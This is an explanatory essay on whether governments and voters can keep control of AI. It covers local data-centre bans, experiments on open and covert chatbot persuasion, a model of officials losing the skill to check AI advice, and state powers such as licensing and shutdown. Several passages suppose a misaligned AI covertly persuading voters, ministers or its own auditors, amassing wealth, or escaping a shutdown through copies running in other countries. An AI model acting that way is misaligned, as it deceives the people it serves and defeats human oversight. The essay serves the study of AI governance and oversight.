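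Data centres are much harder to move than head offices. On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry on 40. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centres outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Voters were worried about water, electricity bills, noise and land. Trapnell doesn't list misaligned AI among their reasons, but a town that refuses land and power to a data centre also limits the AI that could run there.

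The votes also changed expectations for the whole industry. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity that companies plan to add in the United States. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell that week on fears of slower building. Investors would have had less to fear if companies could easily build the same data centres elsewhere.

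A local ban on data centres mostly stops new construction, so voters have the most power before anything is built. Ohio already has more than 200 working data centres, and a company that one town turns away can try another town or another country.

### Persuading people openly and secretly

An AI that could change voters' minds might not need to buy politicians. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for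 doing well.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13–14 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants were very bad at telling them apart.

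In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders.

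These participants had all agreed to a long conversation about a topic the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot pushes a view during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters about a month to get used to it. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

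Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The true effect of the secret persuasion could be zero or nearly 4 points, although a broader measure of opinion did show a small effect.

The secret approach failed partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among users who received the argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

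The two studies are consistent if influence depends on both how many people are reached and how much each is moved. An open conversation that moves people by 21 points would have to reach about one voter in 20 to shift the electorate by 1 point. Few people start such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September, weeks before the midterms.

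A company or a misaligned AI could push harder, but people might notice. Users found even this restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Outside testers could also ask a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers change. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a model trained to persuade might be more effective. One point would also be enough to decide a very close election.

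Neither study tested the people an AI would have most reason to persuade, such as government ministers. Most voters avoid long political conversations, but a minister who asks an AI adviser about policy every day has them regularly. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the related danger that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who audit it.

### Officials who can no longer check

An AI adviser could gain control without persuading anybody if officials lost the ability to judge its advice. Suppose a ministry uses AI to divide up money for flood defences. The AI produces a plan in ten minutes, and the ministry's engineers take three months to review it. After a bad flood, voters want action, so the minister skips the review. The plan works, and the ministry skips the review the next year too. Some engineers leave and others move to emergency work. Ten years later the minister suspects that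 the AI's plan is wrong, but the ministry no longer has anyone who can check it.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that whole governments could gradually lose control to AI. "Policy myopia" is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slower dangers. Crises make human deliberation look too slow, so officials delegate more to AI. They lose skill as a result, which leads them to delegate even more. In this scenario, elections continue, but the winners approve recommendations they can't assess.

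In Sahoo's model, an institution's capacity to challenge AI changes like this:

next year's capacity = this year's × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the skill goes unused)

A ministry that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its capacity a year and has about 16% left after a decade. One that delegates half its decisions and keeps practising loses 4% a year and still has about 66%. In the simulations, governments pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, though with other rates of decline the range is 8 to 50 years. Giving people a formal right to challenge decisions only delays that point, because they need expertise to use the right.

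The model is less informative about the final outcome than it appears. Its equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise. This assumption largely explains why Sahoo finds that capacity ends at the same level however fast it declines. Sahoo argues that rebuilding expertise would cost too much once AI did the work better, but a government that had just suffered an expensive AI failure might well pay to rebuild it. The rates of decline also come from research on other situations, such as firms that outsourced their work.

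The early part of the chain is easier to believe, and governments could address it cheaply. Sahoo suggests protecting the budgets of institutions that prevent disasters and reserving some decisions for people even when AI is faster. The ministry could have its engineers plan one region's flood defences without AI each year to keep up their skills, as pilots do by practising landings without the autopilot.

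Critics of the wider theory of gradual disempowerment say it assumes that institutions served people fairly well to begin with. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied what the American government did on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They concluded in 2014 that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens usually lost.

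If the critics are right, there may be less time before the point of no return than Sahoo's model suggests. If that point is 20% of full capacity and capacity falls by 8% a year, a government that starts at full capacity reaches it in about 19 years, while one that starts at half capacity reaches it in about 11. AI would also be harder to blame. A government that ignores its citizens in 2036 might have ignored them in 1996 too, so researchers would need to know how responsive it was before it used AI.

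### What a state can still do

Governments remain much stronger than any AI system or company in one respect, because they can use force legally.

| Power | What it could achieve | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Slow the growth of an AI's wealth and fund incomes for people | Owners move profits abroad |
| Seize | Take over data centres, shares and money | Copies of the software run elsewhere |
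| License | Keep a dangerous model off the market until it passes tests | The tests miss the danger, or developers work in another country |
| Cut off electricity or computing | Stop a system within minutes | Hospitals and banks stop too |
| Prosecute | Deter people from helping an AI to break the law | No human knew about the crime |

Most of these powers depend on someone noticing the problem in time. In the earlier example, the AI that doubled its money every year went from 2% of the world's wealth to half in under six years. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that AI rules tend to apply late, when a system is already in use and its design is hard to change. Licensing is the main exception, since regulators can examine a model before anyone depends on it. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. The bill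 would still need President Trump's signature, and Hashim made the prediction the morning after the election.

A government must also be able to manage without the system. Suppose that switching off one supplier's AI would cost a country $5 billion a day in lost output, and that people would need 60 days to take over the work. The shutdown would cost $300 billion, so the supplier might not believe a government that threatened it. If trained staff and a second supplier could take over in three days, the cost would fall to $15 billion and the threat would be much more convincing. The government would need to pay for those backups every year, even if it never used them.

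Finally, governments have to agree to shut down an AI together, because software is easy to copy. If an AI runs in two countries and only one shuts it down, it loses the computers there but keeps running in the other country with the same abilities. The first country loses whatever the AI was producing, and the second may gain the customers. Each government might therefore refuse to go first, even if it would prefer a joint shutdown.

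### Slowing down and reaching agreement

Two announcements on 30 November 2026 are an early sign of whether companies and governments are willing to do these things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

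This is a very small counterexample to the idea that competition makes any voluntary delay impossible. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work both continue. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. A harder test would be whether Anthropic kept waiting while a rival took its customers, or whether the rival waited too.

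On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

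The compact is still only a proposal. Almost any government could sign a statement in favour of human control, since it would give up nothing by signing. Independent checks would be harder to agree to, because a country would have to let outsiders examine systems it considers commercial or military secrets. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. That order could help Britain avoid rules that bind only its own companies, but it could also leave Britain without a law for years if the talks stall.

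### Signs that control is slipping or holding

Election results alone wouldn't show whether people were still in control, because Sahoo's governments keep holding elections. These observations would be more worrying:

- Voters elect candidates who promise to restrict AI, the winners have the votes they need, and the restrictions still never take effect.
- A government drops a rule after an AI supplier threatens to withdraw, and officials admit they couldn't run public services without it.
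- Experienced staff leave the offices that check AI, and the government replaces them with more AI.
- A chatbot's political answers shift in one direction, and its owner can't or won't explain why.

Other observations would be reassuring:

- A regulator switches off an important system as a drill, and hospitals and payments keep working.
- Congress passes a licensing law, and officials use it to refuse a model that a powerful company wants to sell.
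- The towns that voted against data centres still have their bans after developers have offered money and gone to court.
- Countries that signed the Manchester Compact let foreign inspectors in, and publish what they find.

How often officials overrule an AI is harder to interpret. Sahoo treats a fall in challenges as a warning, but officials would also challenge an AI less often if its advice improved. Governments could tell which was happening by secretly planting mistakes in some recommendations, much as airport security tests its staff with fake weapons. If officials caught 80 of 100 planted mistakes in 2027 and 75 in 2032, they could still do their job, even if they rarely objected to real advice. If they caught only 20 in 2032, they would be approving decisions they no longer understood.
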